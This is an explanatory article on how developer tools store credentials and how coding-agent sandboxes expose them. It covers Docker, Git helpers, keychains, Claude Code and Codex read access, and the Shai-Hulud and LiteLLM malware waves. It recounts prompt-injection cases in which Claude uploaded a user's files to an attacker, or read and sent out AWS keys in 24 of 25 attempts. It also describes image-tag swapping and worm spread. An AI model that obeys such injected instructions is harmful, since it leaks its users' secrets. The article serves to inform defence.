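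Whether Alice sees the warning depends on how she installed Docker. Docker Desktop, which most people use on Macs and Windows, automatically saves logins in the operating system's keychain. `config.json` then contains a `credsStore` line naming the helper program and an entry for the registry with no password.

A plain installation on Linux has no such arrangement. According to Docker's manual, Docker looks for a helper that works with `pass`, a command-line password manager, and then for one that works with the desktop's Secret Service. If it finds neither, it stores the credentials in `config.json`. Servers and containers often have neither, which is the same problem that GitHub's `gh` has.

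Setting up a credential helper doesn't remove an older login from `config.json`. Docker tells users to log out, which removes the entry, and then log in again. An `auths` value saved before the change may still work.

Typing `docker login -u alice -p s3cret` also leaves the password in the shell history. For scripts, Docker offers `--password-stdin`, which reads the password from another program's output. For Docker Hub, `docker login` now opens a browser by default, so people type their account password into the terminal only if they choose to.

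The password field sometimes contains a complete Google Cloud service account key, which is much more powerful than a registry password. Google's registry accepts such a key as the password for the user name `_json_key`. A developer's post on DEV Community shows that without a credential helper, Docker encodes the user name and key into `auths`. This leaves a long-lived Google Cloud key in `~/.docker`, where a search for JSON key files will not find it. By contrast, passwords for AWS's registry expire after 12 hours.

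### What a registry login allows

With Alice's login, a thief can pull (download) every private image she can access. An image contains the company's program, often its configuration, and sometimes passwords that a developer copied in by mistake. A deleted password can still be in the image, because images are made of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer only hides the copy in the earlier one.

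If Alice also has permission to push (upload) images, the thief can replace one without a kubeconfig. Suppose her company's shop runs the image `registry.example.com/shop:1.4`. The part after the colon is a tag, a label that the owner can normally move from one image to another. The thief pulls the image, adds a program that copies customer orders, and pushes the result under the same tag. Servers that already have the old image may keep using it, but a server without a copy will download the altered one when Kubernetes starts the shop there.

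Companies can prevent this swap by referring to images by digest, a hash calculated from the image's contents. Any change to the image changes the digest, so a server that requests the original digest rejects the altered image. Some registries can also prevent people from moving a tag. These measures protect the servers that use the image, but they don't stop the thief from downloading private code.

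A Docker Hub password gives full access to the account, including its settings. Alice can create a personal access token and log in with that instead. She can make the token read-only, or let it read and write but not delete, and she can set an expiry date. A thief with a read-only token can pull her private images until it expires, but cannot push altered ones, change her password or lock her out. She can also cancel the token without affecting her other machines.

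A personal token still covers all the repositories its owner can reach. A company needs a Docker organization token, which comes with paid plans, to limit access to chosen repositories. GitHub's container registry takes a classic personal access token, so an `auths` entry for `ghcr.io` may also give access to private source code if its owner reused a token with the broad `repo` scope.

Most developers who use an agent only need to pull images on their laptops, because a build server does the pushing. A read-only token is enough for that. The permissions of the token in `config.json` matter even when the agent never uses Docker, because sandboxed commands can still read the file.

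## Keychains, helper programs and short-lived logins

Toolmakers had a better place than plaintext files to store secrets long before coding agents arrived. Apple shipped Keychain with Mac OS 9 in 1999, and Windows and the Linux desktops have similar stores. These stores encrypt their contents on disk, usually with a key that depends on the login password, and a background service returns a secret when a program requests it. Running `cat` on the store's file shows only encrypted data. But Maya's programs, including any command her agent starts, can still request the secret from the service unless the sandbox stops the agent's command.

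### How a credential helper works

Git's developers defined a short text protocol that lets separate programs, called credential helpers, fetch credentials, so Git doesn't need built-in support for every credential store. They released the protocol in Git 1.7.9 in January 2012.

Suppose Maya uses `osxkeychain`, the helper for macOS Keychain, and pushes code to her company's server. The server replies that it needs a login. Git starts the program `git-credential-osxkeychain` with the argument `get` and writes this to its input:

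```
protocol=https
host=git.example.com
```

The helper looks up the host in Keychain and prints:

```
username=maya
password=inv-4c81e0d2
```

Git sends the login to the server. If the server accepts it, Git runs the helper again with `store`, and the helper saves a password that Maya typed for the first time in Keychain. If the server rejects it, Git runs the helper with `erase`, and the helper deletes the entry. The helper named `store`, which writes `~/.git-credentials`, follows the same protocol, so the exchange is the same whether the secret comes from an encrypted store or a plaintext file.

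The request includes the server the login is for, but not who is asking for it. Scripts that need a login can also run `git credential`, which returns the same password.

Users can configure several Git helpers. Git tries them in order until it has a login, and after a successful connection it passes that login to all of them to save. If someone adds a keychain helper but leaves an old `store` line in place, the `store` helper will keep saving logins in plaintext.

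### The same pattern in other tools

| Tool | Since | What it sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's keyring library | About 2009 | A service name and a user name | A password |
| Git | 2012 | A protocol and a host | A user name and password |
| Docker | 2016 | The registry's address | A user name and secret |
| AWS tools, with `credential_process` | By 2018 | Nothing beyond the command in the config file | An access key, optionally with a session token and expiry time |
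| kubectl, with an `exec` entry | 2018 | Optionally, details of the cluster | A token or certificate, optionally with an expiry time |

The helper in Docker's `credsStore` line is a program whose full name starts with `docker-credential-`. Keyring differs from the rest because Python programs call it directly. Twine, for example, passes it the registry's address as the service name and gets back the PyPI token.

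The expiry time in the last two rows made short-lived logins practical. If a user pastes tokens into a file by hand, a one-hour lifetime means pasting a new one every hour. A helper can fetch the new token itself, so Maya may not notice that her AWS credentials changed during the day. Git added an expiry field only in 2023, in version 2.40.

GitHub recommends Git 2.46 or newer for expiring logins with its `gh` tool, because `gh` can then mark a token as one that other helpers shouldn't save. With an older Git, a caching helper may keep the token and reuse it after it has expired. The `--expiring` option is only a preference, so a GitHub server that doesn't support it issues a token with no end date.

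The program that fetches the short-lived token needs its own login, which is stored somewhere on the machine. It may be in a keychain, in a password manager that requires a fingerprint, or in a plaintext file, as with the AWS login that an EKS kubeconfig relies on.

### Why plaintext survived

An encrypted store needs somebody to unlock it. Microsoft's *Linux Platform APIs* explains that Linux has no single counterpart to Keychain. The closest equivalent, the Secret Service, is tied to one user's session, and unlocking it typically takes a graphical prompt. A rented server that Maya reaches over SSH has no desktop on which to show the prompt. A Mac can have the same problem over SSH.

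Containers usually have no such service, and neither do many installations of WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows. A `config.json` copied into WSL often names `docker-credential-desktop.exe`, a Windows program, and the login fails if Docker can't find it. The usual advice online is to delete the `credsStore` line, which fixes the login but makes Docker save the next password in `config.json` in base64.

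Toolmakers have to decide what a tool does when there is no credential store. Refusing to run annoys people. Some versions of the desktop program from Neo4j, the database company, would not start on Linux without the GNOME keyring, but later ones fall back to something else. `gh` and Docker fall back to their plaintext files. Python's keyring reports an error instead, and users who want a plaintext file must install a separate package. A developer who gets that error may well put the token in `.pypirc`, which is also plaintext.

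Logins can stay in a file after a tool switches to a keychain. Heroku (2026), which hosts web applications, made the system keychain the default for its command-line tool on July 1, 2026, with version 11.8.0. Until then, the tool had kept its logins in `.netrc`. The change applies from the user's next login, if a keychain is available, so the login of someone who stays logged in remains in `.netrc`.

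Convenience explains much of the rest, as with Git's `store` helper on servers.

### The dispute over encrypting local secrets

Toolmakers have argued for at least twenty years about whether to keep passwords in plaintext files. The developers of Pidgin, a chat program, made the best-known case for doing so. They reasoned that a program that logs in unattended must be able to recover the password, so any other program with the same rights can recover it too. In their view, scrambling the password would only mislead users about how safe it was. Git's developers similarly attach a warning to the `store` helper and leave the choice to the user.

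GitHub's developers evidently consider it insecure to write a token to a file, since they named the option for doing so `--insecure-storage`. OpenAI keeps its staff's Codex logins in the "secure OS keyring", according to its *Running Codex safely*. The manual for Magit, a Git interface for the Emacs editor, calls not wanting secrets in plain text a "good choice", but the default it describes saves them in a plaintext file, `~/.authinfo`. The newer *Storing a Token* tells users who don't want plaintext secrets to switch to an encrypted version of the file.

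The main reason to encrypt a credential store is to protect copies of it. Full-disk encryption already protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but not a backup on an unencrypted drive, a home directory synced to another computer, or an archive that a developer sends to the support desk without checking its contents. If the store itself is encrypted, nobody can read these copies without the password. Encrypting the store also defeats malware that only collects files from a list of known paths.

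GNOME Keyring, the usual credential store on Linux desktops, encrypts secrets on the disk. Once the store is unlocked, however, any program in the session can request them. Its developers have described the idea that one program can hide information from another running under the same login as security theater.

Pidgin's argument was sound for programs with equal rights. A sandboxed command has fewer rights than the tool that saved the secret, so encryption gives more protection against it than the file's defenders allowed for. A write-restricting sandbox lets commands read files by design, but it can block requests to a keychain service.

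### Whether a request from the sandbox reaches the store

When a sandboxed command starts a helper, the helper runs in the same sandbox. The keychain service started when Maya logged in and runs outside the sandbox. The helper can therefore get credentials from the keychain only if the sandbox lets it connect to the service.

On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox appears to stop `gh` from reaching Keychain, according to *Sandbox troubleshooting*, part of the manual for Apache Magpie, a framework that open-source maintainers use to run coding agents. The manual reports that a sandboxed `gh` can't reach the system services behind Keychain, so the token lookup returns nothing and `gh` sends its request without a login. GitHub then returns error 401, "Requires authentication".

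That error is better evidence than the more common one, in which `gh` calls the token in the keyring invalid. `gh` also gives this message when it can't reach GitHub to check the token. In April 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported seeing it. The reply in *Ask mode cannot use valid gh auth, but Agent mode can* was that the sandbox had blocked the network and the keychain entry was fine. A sandbox that produces this message may still let a command read the token, because printing it needs no network.

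On macOS, whether commands run by Codex can reach Keychain may depend on whether the user has turned on network access. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an analysis of the source code from February, found that the sandbox profile forbids everything it doesn't list, and that turning on network access adds permission to contact a service called `com.apple.SecurityServer`. One of Apple's own sandbox profiles has the same permission, under a comment about the older certificate and keychain system. The link to Keychain is an inference from these rules, and the analysis doesn't include a test of it. Aident AI, a software vendor, relays a user report of `gh` commands that depend on Keychain failing inside Codex's sandbox and working outside it, which is consistent with the default setting, where network access is off.

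On Linux, programs reach the Secret Service through a Unix socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. Claude Code blocks these sockets with a seccomp filter, but Anthropic lists the filter as optional, and the sandbox starts without it. With the filter in place, the kernel refuses to create the socket before it checks any path. Apache Magpie confirmed this with the background service that holds signing keys, where signed commits failed even after it had opened the right directories. The filter should also stop requests to the Secret Service, though Apache Magpie did not test `gh` with a Linux keyring.

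On Linux, the only setting that lifts the Unix socket filter is `allowAllUnixSockets`, which opens every socket reachable from the sandbox. A developer who turns it on to sign commits may also give sandboxed commands access to the keyring.

Many developers who use WSL point Git at a Windows credential helper so that both systems share one login. WSL starts Windows programs by sending Windows a request over a Unix socket. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can block these requests only if the optional filter is present. Without it, a sandboxed Linux command can probably start the Windows helper, which then runs outside the sandbox with Maya's Windows login.

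| Where the command runs | Can it get a secret from the store? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, macOS | No, in Apache Magpie's experience with `gh` |
| Claude Code, Linux, with the socket filter | Probably not |
| Claude Code, Linux, without the filter | Probably, if the store is unlocked |
| Claude Code, WSL, without the filter | Probably, through a Windows helper |
| Codex, macOS, network off | Probably not |
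| Codex, macOS, network on | Possibly |
| Either agent, outside the sandbox | Yes, unless the store prompts the user and she refuses |

### When Keychain prompts the user

Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs* describes Keychain as having per-process access control, which the Linux stores mostly lack. An entry can list the programs that may read it without a prompt, and macOS prompts the user when any other program tries. How well this works depends on the tool that created the entry.

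*Skipping the lock*, by the security vendor Silverfort, compares two Anthropic programs. If another process tries to read the login of Claude Desktop, the chat application, macOS makes the user authenticate again. Any process running as the user can silently read Claude Code's keychain entry, which also holds credentials for the MCP servers the user has connected. A thief could use the login and these credentials from another computer. Silverfort calls this a design weakness and not a vulnerability.

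Interpreters cause a similar problem. If a Python script saves a secret through keyring, the program on the list is Python. According to keyring's documentation, any other script run by the same copy of Python can then read the secret without a prompt. That includes a test script an agent has just written, if it runs outside the sandbox.

### Getting a token from the tool itself

Like `az`, `gh` has a command that prints its token, documented in GitHub's *gh auth token*. `gcloud` has an equivalent. Because `gh` is normally allowed to read its own Keychain entry, running the command outside the sandbox prints the token without a prompt.

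`gh` often runs outside the sandbox, because the sandbox breaks it on macOS and Anthropic's remedy is to exclude it. In Apache Magpie's tests with Claude Code 2.1.278, a plain `gh api` call ran outside the sandbox, but such a call stayed inside if its output went to a file or to another program such as `head`. A script that calls `gh` also stayed inside, so on a Mac it can't get a token through `gh`. The script can still read the token directly if it is in `hosts.yml` and the file is readable.

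Permission rules can reopen the route because, according to Anthropic, a rule that lets a command run without a prompt also approves a retry of that command outside the sandbox. Suppose Maya has allowed all `gh` commands because the prompts annoyed her. If a sandboxed `gh` command fails and Claude retries it outside the sandbox, she gets no prompt. An extra rule can force a prompt for every such retry.

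Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* shows how much configuration it takes to let an agent use a tool without giving it the tool's token. The setup runs `gh` outside the sandbox, forbids `gh auth token` and `gh auth refresh`, and requires the user's approval for dozens of subcommands that change something. Adding a `gh` alias or extension also needs approval, because either can run other programs outside the sandbox. The agent may not run `aws`, `gcloud`, `az` or `kubectl` at all.

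These rules keep the token secret, but the agent can still use it. Under the same configuration, `gh search`, `gh repo view` and `gh pr diff` run without a prompt, with Maya's login and outside the sandbox's network limits. A prompt injection could make the agent read private code from any repository she can open, without the token ever appearing in the session. Limiting the token to one repository protects against this better than hiding the token does.

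## 2025: coding agents are given read access to the whole disk

The companies that released the first coding agents for developers' own machines treated reading files as safe. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Claude Code could read files freely when it launched in February 2025, but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. A few shell commands that Anthropic considered harmless ran without a prompt, including `cat`, which prints a file.

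Users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more they saw. Sandboxing was meant to reduce the prompts by letting commands run inside the sandbox without approval, and Anthropic later measured 84% fewer prompts. This goal was a reason to leave reads unrestricted, since every blocked read would either break a command or cause another prompt.

### Codex blocks writes and the network

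OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as an experimental program. In its most independent mode, Full Auto, it ran shell commands without asking, and OpenAI's early README described this as "network-disabled and directory-sandboxed". On a Mac, the Seatbelt sandbox let those commands read the whole disk but write only to a few places, such as the project folder, the temporary directory and Codex's own folder, `~/.codex`. On Linux, Codex had no sandbox by default. OpenAI recommended running it in a Docker container that held the repository, with a firewall that blocked all traffic except to OpenAI's API.

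This left careful Linux users better protected than Mac users. If Maya followed the advice on Linux, her home directory was not in the container, so commands could not open `~/.aws/credentials`, as they could on a Mac.

By July 2025 Codex had three sandbox modes. `read-only` was the default, and OpenAI wrote in the configuration manual that commands in this mode "can read any file on disk".

| Mode | Reading | Writing | Network |
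|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Any file | Nowhere | Blocked |
| `workspace-write` | Any file | The project folder, plus the temporary directory on macOS | Blocked unless the user turns it on |
| `danger-full-access` | Any file | Anywhere | Open |

Choosing `read-only` stops commands from changing a user's keys, but not from reading them. The approval settings didn't help either. Under `on-failure`, Codex asked Maya only about commands that failed in the sandbox, and reading `~/.netrc` did not fail, so Codex did not ask her.

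OpenAI did protect credentials in environment variables. Codex passed only a few basic variables to commands and removed any whose name contained KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. If Maya kept a payment key in `PAYMENTS_API_KEY`, commands would not receive it, but they could still read the line in her startup file that set it. OpenAI's sample configuration also allows commands by default to run in a login shell, which reads startup files like `~/.bash_profile` and so may set the variable again.

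### Claude Code's sandbox and its two lists

Anthropic announced an optional sandbox for Claude Code on October 20, 2025. It promised that Claude could "only access or modify specific directories". But the manual listed the default as "Read access to the entire computer, except certain denied directories", and did not name those directories. Anyone who read only the announcement would have been misled about whether Claude could read their credential files.

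Anthropic also published the code behind the sandbox, called the sandbox runtime, for other developers to use. It handles reading and writing in opposite ways, as this invented configuration shows:

```
"filesystem": {
  "allowWrite": ["."],
  "denyRead": []
}
```

Commands can write only to the places listed in `allowWrite`, which here contains just the project folder. They can read everything except the places listed in `denyRead`, which is empty here, so they can read the whole disk.

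The difference matters most when someone makes a mistake. If Maya leaves out a folder that her build writes to, the build fails and she adds it. But if she leaves `~/.config/gh` off the list of blocked reads, everything works as before, and she may not notice until someone steals her login. She also has to check that list whenever she installs a tool, since the tool may save its login somewhere new.

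On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Code on the web, which runs in a sandbox on the company's servers and keeps real credentials out of it. Git inside the sandbox logs in with a limited credential. A proxy outside checks each request, for instance to confirm that it pushes only to the expected branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. Keeping credentials out is much easier on a new machine than on a laptop where a dozen tools have already saved their logins.

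### The same default in other agents

Commands in each of these early sandboxes could read nearly the whole disk. The sandboxes differed in what else they allowed:

| Agent | Date | On by default? | Commands could write to | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, macOS | April 2025 | In Full Auto mode | The project, temporary files and `~/.codex` | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI (Google), macOS | June 2025 | No | The project and a few other folders | Open |
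| Claude Code | October 2025 | No | The project | Approved hosts |
| Cursor, macOS | October 2025 | Yes | The project and temporary files | Blocked |

Gemini CLI's default protected credentials the least, because a command could read a key and send it anywhere. GitHub's Copilot coding agent could not read a developer's home directory, because it ran in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers.

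Smaller vendors made the same choice. Kilo, which makes a coding agent, leaves its sandbox off by default and warns that an agent inside it can still read any file the user can. Zed, a code editor with an agent, asks the user before a command writes outside the allowed directories, contacts a host or leaves the sandbox, but not before it reads a file. Factory allows all reads except those of listed paths. Unlike Claude Code's list, Factory's also applies to the agent's built-in file tools.

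### Why vendors left reading open

Almost every command reads files outside the project. When Maya runs her Python tests, the system loads the interpreter and its libraries from folders such as `/usr` and `/lib`, and Python may need certificates from `/etc`. If the sandbox denied all reads, she would have to find and allow each of these folders before any test could run. runok, a tool that checks and sandboxes agents' commands, always permits reading. Its *Security Model* explains that restricting reads "would break most practical workflows".

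This is a good argument for leaving system folders readable, and they rarely hold a developer's keys. It is weaker for the home directory, although toolchains are installed there too. Rust, for example, normally installs itself in `~/.rustup` and `~/.cargo`, and it also saves the token for publishing packages in `~/.cargo`. Hiding the whole home directory would break many builds, but leaving all of `~/.cargo` readable would expose the token.

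Command-line tools also have to read their own credential files to log in. The developers of Koda, a small open-source agent, give this reason for leaving such files readable and say that they follow Codex. Koda's documentation lists 19 directories and seven files, among them `~/.aws`, `~/.kube`, `~/.netrc` and `~/.npmrc`, that commands may read but not change. Koda blocks reading only for the database that holds its own API keys, because no sandboxed command has a legitimate use for them. By that logic, a test run should not be able to read `~/.pypirc`, since tests don't publish packages. But Koda's sandbox doesn't distinguish between commands, so every other command can also read a file that `aws` needs.

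The remaining argument is that a secret does little harm if it can't leave the machine. runok's developers list the main risks as file changes and data leaving over the network, and don't include reading. Koda's developers add that hiding credential files while the network is open would be "security theater", because a model could also get tokens from environment variables or from a tool that prints them. However, Koda's documentation lists network limits as future work.

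The login argument and the network argument conflict. With the network off, as in Codex, `aws` can read its key but can't reach AWS, so leaving the file readable gains Maya nothing. Once she turns the network on, `aws` works, but any other program she runs with network access can send her key out. Approving only a few hosts, as Claude Code does, is a compromise.

An attacker can steal files through a single approved host. Anthropic describes a flaw that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which must contact Anthropic's API to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was approved. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to accept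 only requests with the session's own token.

Koda's developers also point out that reading changes nothing on the disk, and that a user watching the terminal sees whatever the model sees. That may be true, but many people turn on a sandbox so they don't have to watch. A leaked key is also harder to recover from than a deleted file, which Maya can often restore from Git.

### The objection of November 2025

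thomas34298 publicly objected to this access on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval* (the CWD is the current working directory). The poster wrote that if a user asks Codex to open a private SSH key, it will usually decline because of "safety concerns". But the sandbox doesn't prevent the read and Codex doesn't ask for approval, so a prompt injection could be enough to get the key.

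The sandbox was working as OpenAI had designed it. Willison (2025) called its isolation strong in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, published the same month. The guarantees listed there cover writing files and network access, but not reading files.

The complaint was partly about OpenAI's wording. In August, OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) said Codex would need users' approval "to work outside the working directory". The poster, then a new user, took this to mean Codex could not extract secrets from the rest of the computer. OpenAI has since written more precisely that Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace. But on another page, OpenAI described the sandbox as limiting which files the model can access.

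The poster was right that a refusal is no barrier, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic. In an internal exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack, because the request looked legitimate coming from the user. Codex is a different model, but there is little reason to expect it to refuse well-disguised requests much more dependably.

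### Running the agent in a container

According to thomas34298, Codex's developers closed reports of the problem and suggested running the agent "in a docker container or VM". The poster agreed that this works but thought only a minority of users did it.

Running the agent in a container that holds only the project keeps it from reading credentials in the home directory, because the home directory isn't there. Anthropic chose this kind of separation for Cowork, whose first version ran in a full virtual machine. Only the user's selected folder and the `.claude` folder were visible inside, and the user's credentials stayed in the keychain outside. Anthropic reasoned that office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands but developers usually can, so it kept the lighter sandbox for Claude Code, which starts faster and works with the tools already on the machine.

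Containers have drawbacks that lead developers to avoid them. Maya has to reinstall her toolchain inside the container, and if the agent needs GitHub there, she has to log in again, which may leave a plaintext token in the container. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so companies can inspect what happened only afterwards, from exported logs.

### Is the agent program the wrong place for the limit?

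In June 2026, developers argued over a request for a feature that would keep chosen files from Codex. Several opponents thought the agent program was the wrong place to enforce such a limit and preferred file permissions, a separate account or a container. If only the agent's own read tool respected the list of excluded files, Codex could still search a project for a word, find it in a file of secrets and send the matching line to the model, even though nobody had asked for that file. Users would then feel safer than they were.

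Supporters replied that Codex already runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which can block reads of a file as easily as writes to it. One developer had modified Codex so that all its tools, including the one that reads files, ran in the sandbox, and reported that the change worked.

The opponents' argument holds for a list that only the agent's own code enforces. It doesn't apply to rules enforced by the operating system, and OpenAI was already using such a rule to block writes. If that is the right way to block writes, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be right for reads.

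They had a stronger point about builds. A command such as `make` may need to read a password file, and a sandbox that allows this normally lets every script that `make` starts read the file too. Hiding files can also lead the agent to look for another way to read them. One developer who had hidden files from Codex had to tell it that the missing files were not an error, and that it must not look for their contents in places such as the Git history.

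### The agents' own login files

Coding agents also added credentials of their own to the home directory. Codex's early instructions told users to put an OpenAI API key in an environment variable and, to make it permanent, to add the `export` line to a startup file such as `~/.zshrc`. This stored the key in plaintext where the agent's commands could read it.

Codex now saves its own login credentials. Agent Safehouse found four storage options in the source code: a file, the operating system's keychain, the keychain with a file as a fallback, and memory only. OpenAI's sample configuration lists the file as the default.

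| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `~/.codex/auth.json` | An OpenAI API key, or the access and refresh tokens from signing in with ChatGPT |
| `~/.codex/.credentials.json` | Logins for MCP servers, when Codex doesn't use the keychain |
| `~/.claude/.credentials.json` | Claude Code's login on Linux, and on a Mac when the Keychain is unavailable |

Codex gives `auth.json` owner-only permissions, and Claude Code does the same with its own credential file. Any command that runs as Maya can still read both files, even in a sandbox that restricts only writes. If she uses both agents, a command started by either one can read the other's login. A thief who steals her API key can use OpenAI's models at her expense.

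Sandboxed commands can read `.credentials.json` by default, although Anthropic lists it among the files they can never change. There is less reason than usual to leave an agent's own login readable, because Claude Code and Codex run outside their sandboxes and can read their logins there. A sandboxed command rarely needs the file unless it starts another copy of the agent.

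## 2025 and 2026: what malware took from developers' machines

The best evidence of what these files hold comes from malware. Since September 2025, several waves of malicious packages have searched developers' computers for passwords and tokens, and one wave left what it found where researchers could count it. Truffle Security's *What secrets to expect on your filesystem* points out that such malware doesn't need to exploit a security flaw, because it runs under the developer's own account. It can therefore read the same files as a command in a sandbox that restricts writes.

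The comparison is good for files but weaker for everything else, because malware outside a sandbox also has open network access and can read all of the user's environment variables and request tokens from other tools.

### The November 2025 wave

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It first appeared in npm packages in September 2025. A larger wave began on November 24, and GitGuardian had counted 754 infected packages by November 26. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) found that 99% of infections came from a script that npm ran before it installed the package.

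The September version sent some of the secrets it stole to a single web address, which soon limited how much it accepted. In November, the worm used the victim's own GitHub token to create a public repository and uploaded the secrets there. If it found no token, it looked for a repository from an earlier victim, took the token stored in it, and uploaded the new victim's secrets to the earlier victim's account. As a result, the secrets in a repository did not always belong to the account's owner.

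Each upload had up to five files. One held the machine's environment variables. Another described the machine and included the GitHub token used for the upload, and a third held the results of a local TruffleHog scan. The file meant for cloud secrets was almost always empty. Wiz suspects a bug, because the code queried AWS, Google Cloud and Azure in turn, and an error at any of them would have lost the results from all three.

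### What GitGuardian counted

GitGuardian analyzed 20,649 of these repositories. The worm's scan results listed 8.3 million findings, many of them false alarms. These included a large number of supposed logins for Box, a file-storage service, which came from a component of the malware itself. GitGuardian ran its own detection software over the results, also searched the environment variables, and, where it could, tested whether the secrets still worked.

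That left 294,842 findings of 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 (about 11%) still worked when GitGuardian tested them. The share was probably higher at the time of the theft, because some owners had revoked their credentials before the test.

According to Wiz, more than half of the secrets that TruffleHog had confirmed as working were JSON Web Tokens, signed tokens that usually expire quickly. Only 25 of them still worked on December 1, a week after the attack, compared with over 60% of the stolen npm tokens. npm revoked its long-lived classic tokens on December 9.

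Each secret appeared 8.9 times on average. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) says that secrets that still worked appeared roughly eight times each on the same machine. That is doubtful, because the report counts 6,943 machines and 20,649 repositories, about three for each machine, and some of the copies are probably the same file uploaded again. GitGuardian's first analysis said only that a secret appeared in about eight places.

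The report's web edition has a chart of secrets per machine, grouped here into wider bands:

| Secrets found | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 3,869 | 56% |
| 10–20 | 1,040 | 15% |
| 20–50 | 857 | 12% |
| 50–100 | 772 | 11% |
| More than 100 | 405 | 6% |

So 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, as GitGuardian states beside the chart. The PDF edition gives about 30%, which looks like a mistake because that is the share with more than 20.

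The chart doesn't count unique secrets, however. Even if every machine had the lowest number of findings in its band, the total would be about 106,000, more than three times the number of unique secrets. Either the chart counts several copies of a secret on one machine, or many machines held the same secret. A machine with 16 findings may have had only two keys.

### Build servers and laptops

GitGuardian classed 59% of the 6,943 machines as CI/CD runners (build servers), which leaves about 2,850 personal machines. Some later accounts misleadingly call all 6,943 "developer machines".

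GitGuardian's first analysis reported that about 20% of the machines were GitHub runners. That figure covers only GitHub's build service, while the other covers all build services, including GitLab's and Jenkins, so both can be right. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would mean that 39% of machines belonged to the other services, and Wiz found GitHub Actions far ahead of each of them in its data. Between November and March, GitGuardian may also have changed how it identified GitHub runners or removed duplicates. Wiz classed only 23% of infections as developer machines, so the share of laptops could be even lower than GitGuardian's numbers imply.

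Build servers receive many secrets as environment variables and may have no credential files at all. Cabra's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* describes one GitLab job at a financial company whose environment variables alone contained 18 secrets. One was a Google Cloud service account key that still worked three days after the attack became public. Cabra works for Entro, a security vendor that linked the stolen data to 1,195 organizations.

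Every upload included the environment variables, but the local file search ran in only about two thirds of cases, so the totals are a poor measure of what is in home directories. The totals also include many GitHub tokens because the worm needed one for each upload. GitGuardian believes its figures are too low for developers' machines, since the worm didn't search the folders where agents keep their memory and logs. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it gains from a high estimate, but its point about agent folders is sound.

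In the newest figures for laptops alone, GitGuardian found an average of 150 secrets per laptop among companies trying out its laptop scanner. Some machines had thousands, so a typical laptop probably has fewer than 150. SecurityBrief US quotes the company's chief executive as saying that cloud, identity and secret-management credentials made up 22% of the unique secrets, and that 40% of secrets were in the folders and logs of AI tools. GitGuardian's own announcement applies the 40% only to secrets it rated high or critical, which is the safer claim to use. Even under that narrower claim, deleting a token from `.npmrc` may leave a copy in an agent's log.

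The scanner looks in more places than the worm did, and the participants were companies worried enough about the problem to try a new product, so these numbers aren't evidence that laptops became ten times worse after November.

### How a stolen publishing token spreads the worm

Most malware steals secrets and stops there. Shai-Hulud uses some of them to reach its next victims.

Suppose Maya maintains ten npm packages and her `~/.npmrc` contains a token that can publish all of them. The worm finds the token and looks up which packages it covers on npm. It downloads the latest version of each, adds its own files and an install script, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the original code still works, so users of the package see nothing wrong. If someone who installs the infected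 version also has a publishing token, the worm infects that person's packages in the same way.

According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), the August 2026 version needed a token that had write access and could publish without two-factor authentication, such as a 2FA-bypass token. The session token from `npm login` does not qualify.

The August wave began with keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. Someone pushed malicious code to its repository at 9:02 UTC on August 4, and by 13:20 the worm had reached 433 other packages, according to StepSecurity (2026). The worm relied on an install script, so it mainly threatened people who had not yet moved to npm 12 or who had allowed such scripts.

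The worm also uses GitHub tokens to spread. Elastic found that it could add files to other repositories, including a Claude Code hook that runs when someone starts a session in the project. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover hooks, so the malicious code would run with the user's full access. The worm made these changes under the author name "claude", so a developer could easily mistake them for an agent's routine work. In the sample Unit 42 examined, the hook failed because the worm had put its main program in a different folder, but the equivalent trick for VS Code worked.

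At least one wave began without a stolen token. In May 2026 attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries that used trusted publishing and so had no stored publishing token. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how they planted code in the project's build cache through a pull request and waited eight hours for an ordinary release to load it. The code then took a short-lived token from the build server's memory and exchanged it for the right to publish.

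### LiteLLM, March 2026

TeamPCP, the group that claimed the TanStack attack, had already used LiteLLM to collect credentials. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many AI models through one interface, and its users download it millions of times a day. On March 24, 2026, two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI and were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner they ran on their build servers.

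The Hacker News (2026), in an article contributed by a partner to promote GitGuardian's products, lists SSH keys, Docker configurations and credentials for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud among what the malware collected. It adds that 1,705 other PyPI packages would have automatically installed the compromised versions of LiteLLM. One of them was dspy, which has five million downloads a month, so a developer could have lost a cloud key by installing dspy without ever having heard of LiteLLM. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

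npm's block on install scripts would not have helped against this method. The attack used a `.pth` file, which Python processes each time it starts, so a coding agent that ran any Python test with the affected installation could have set it off.

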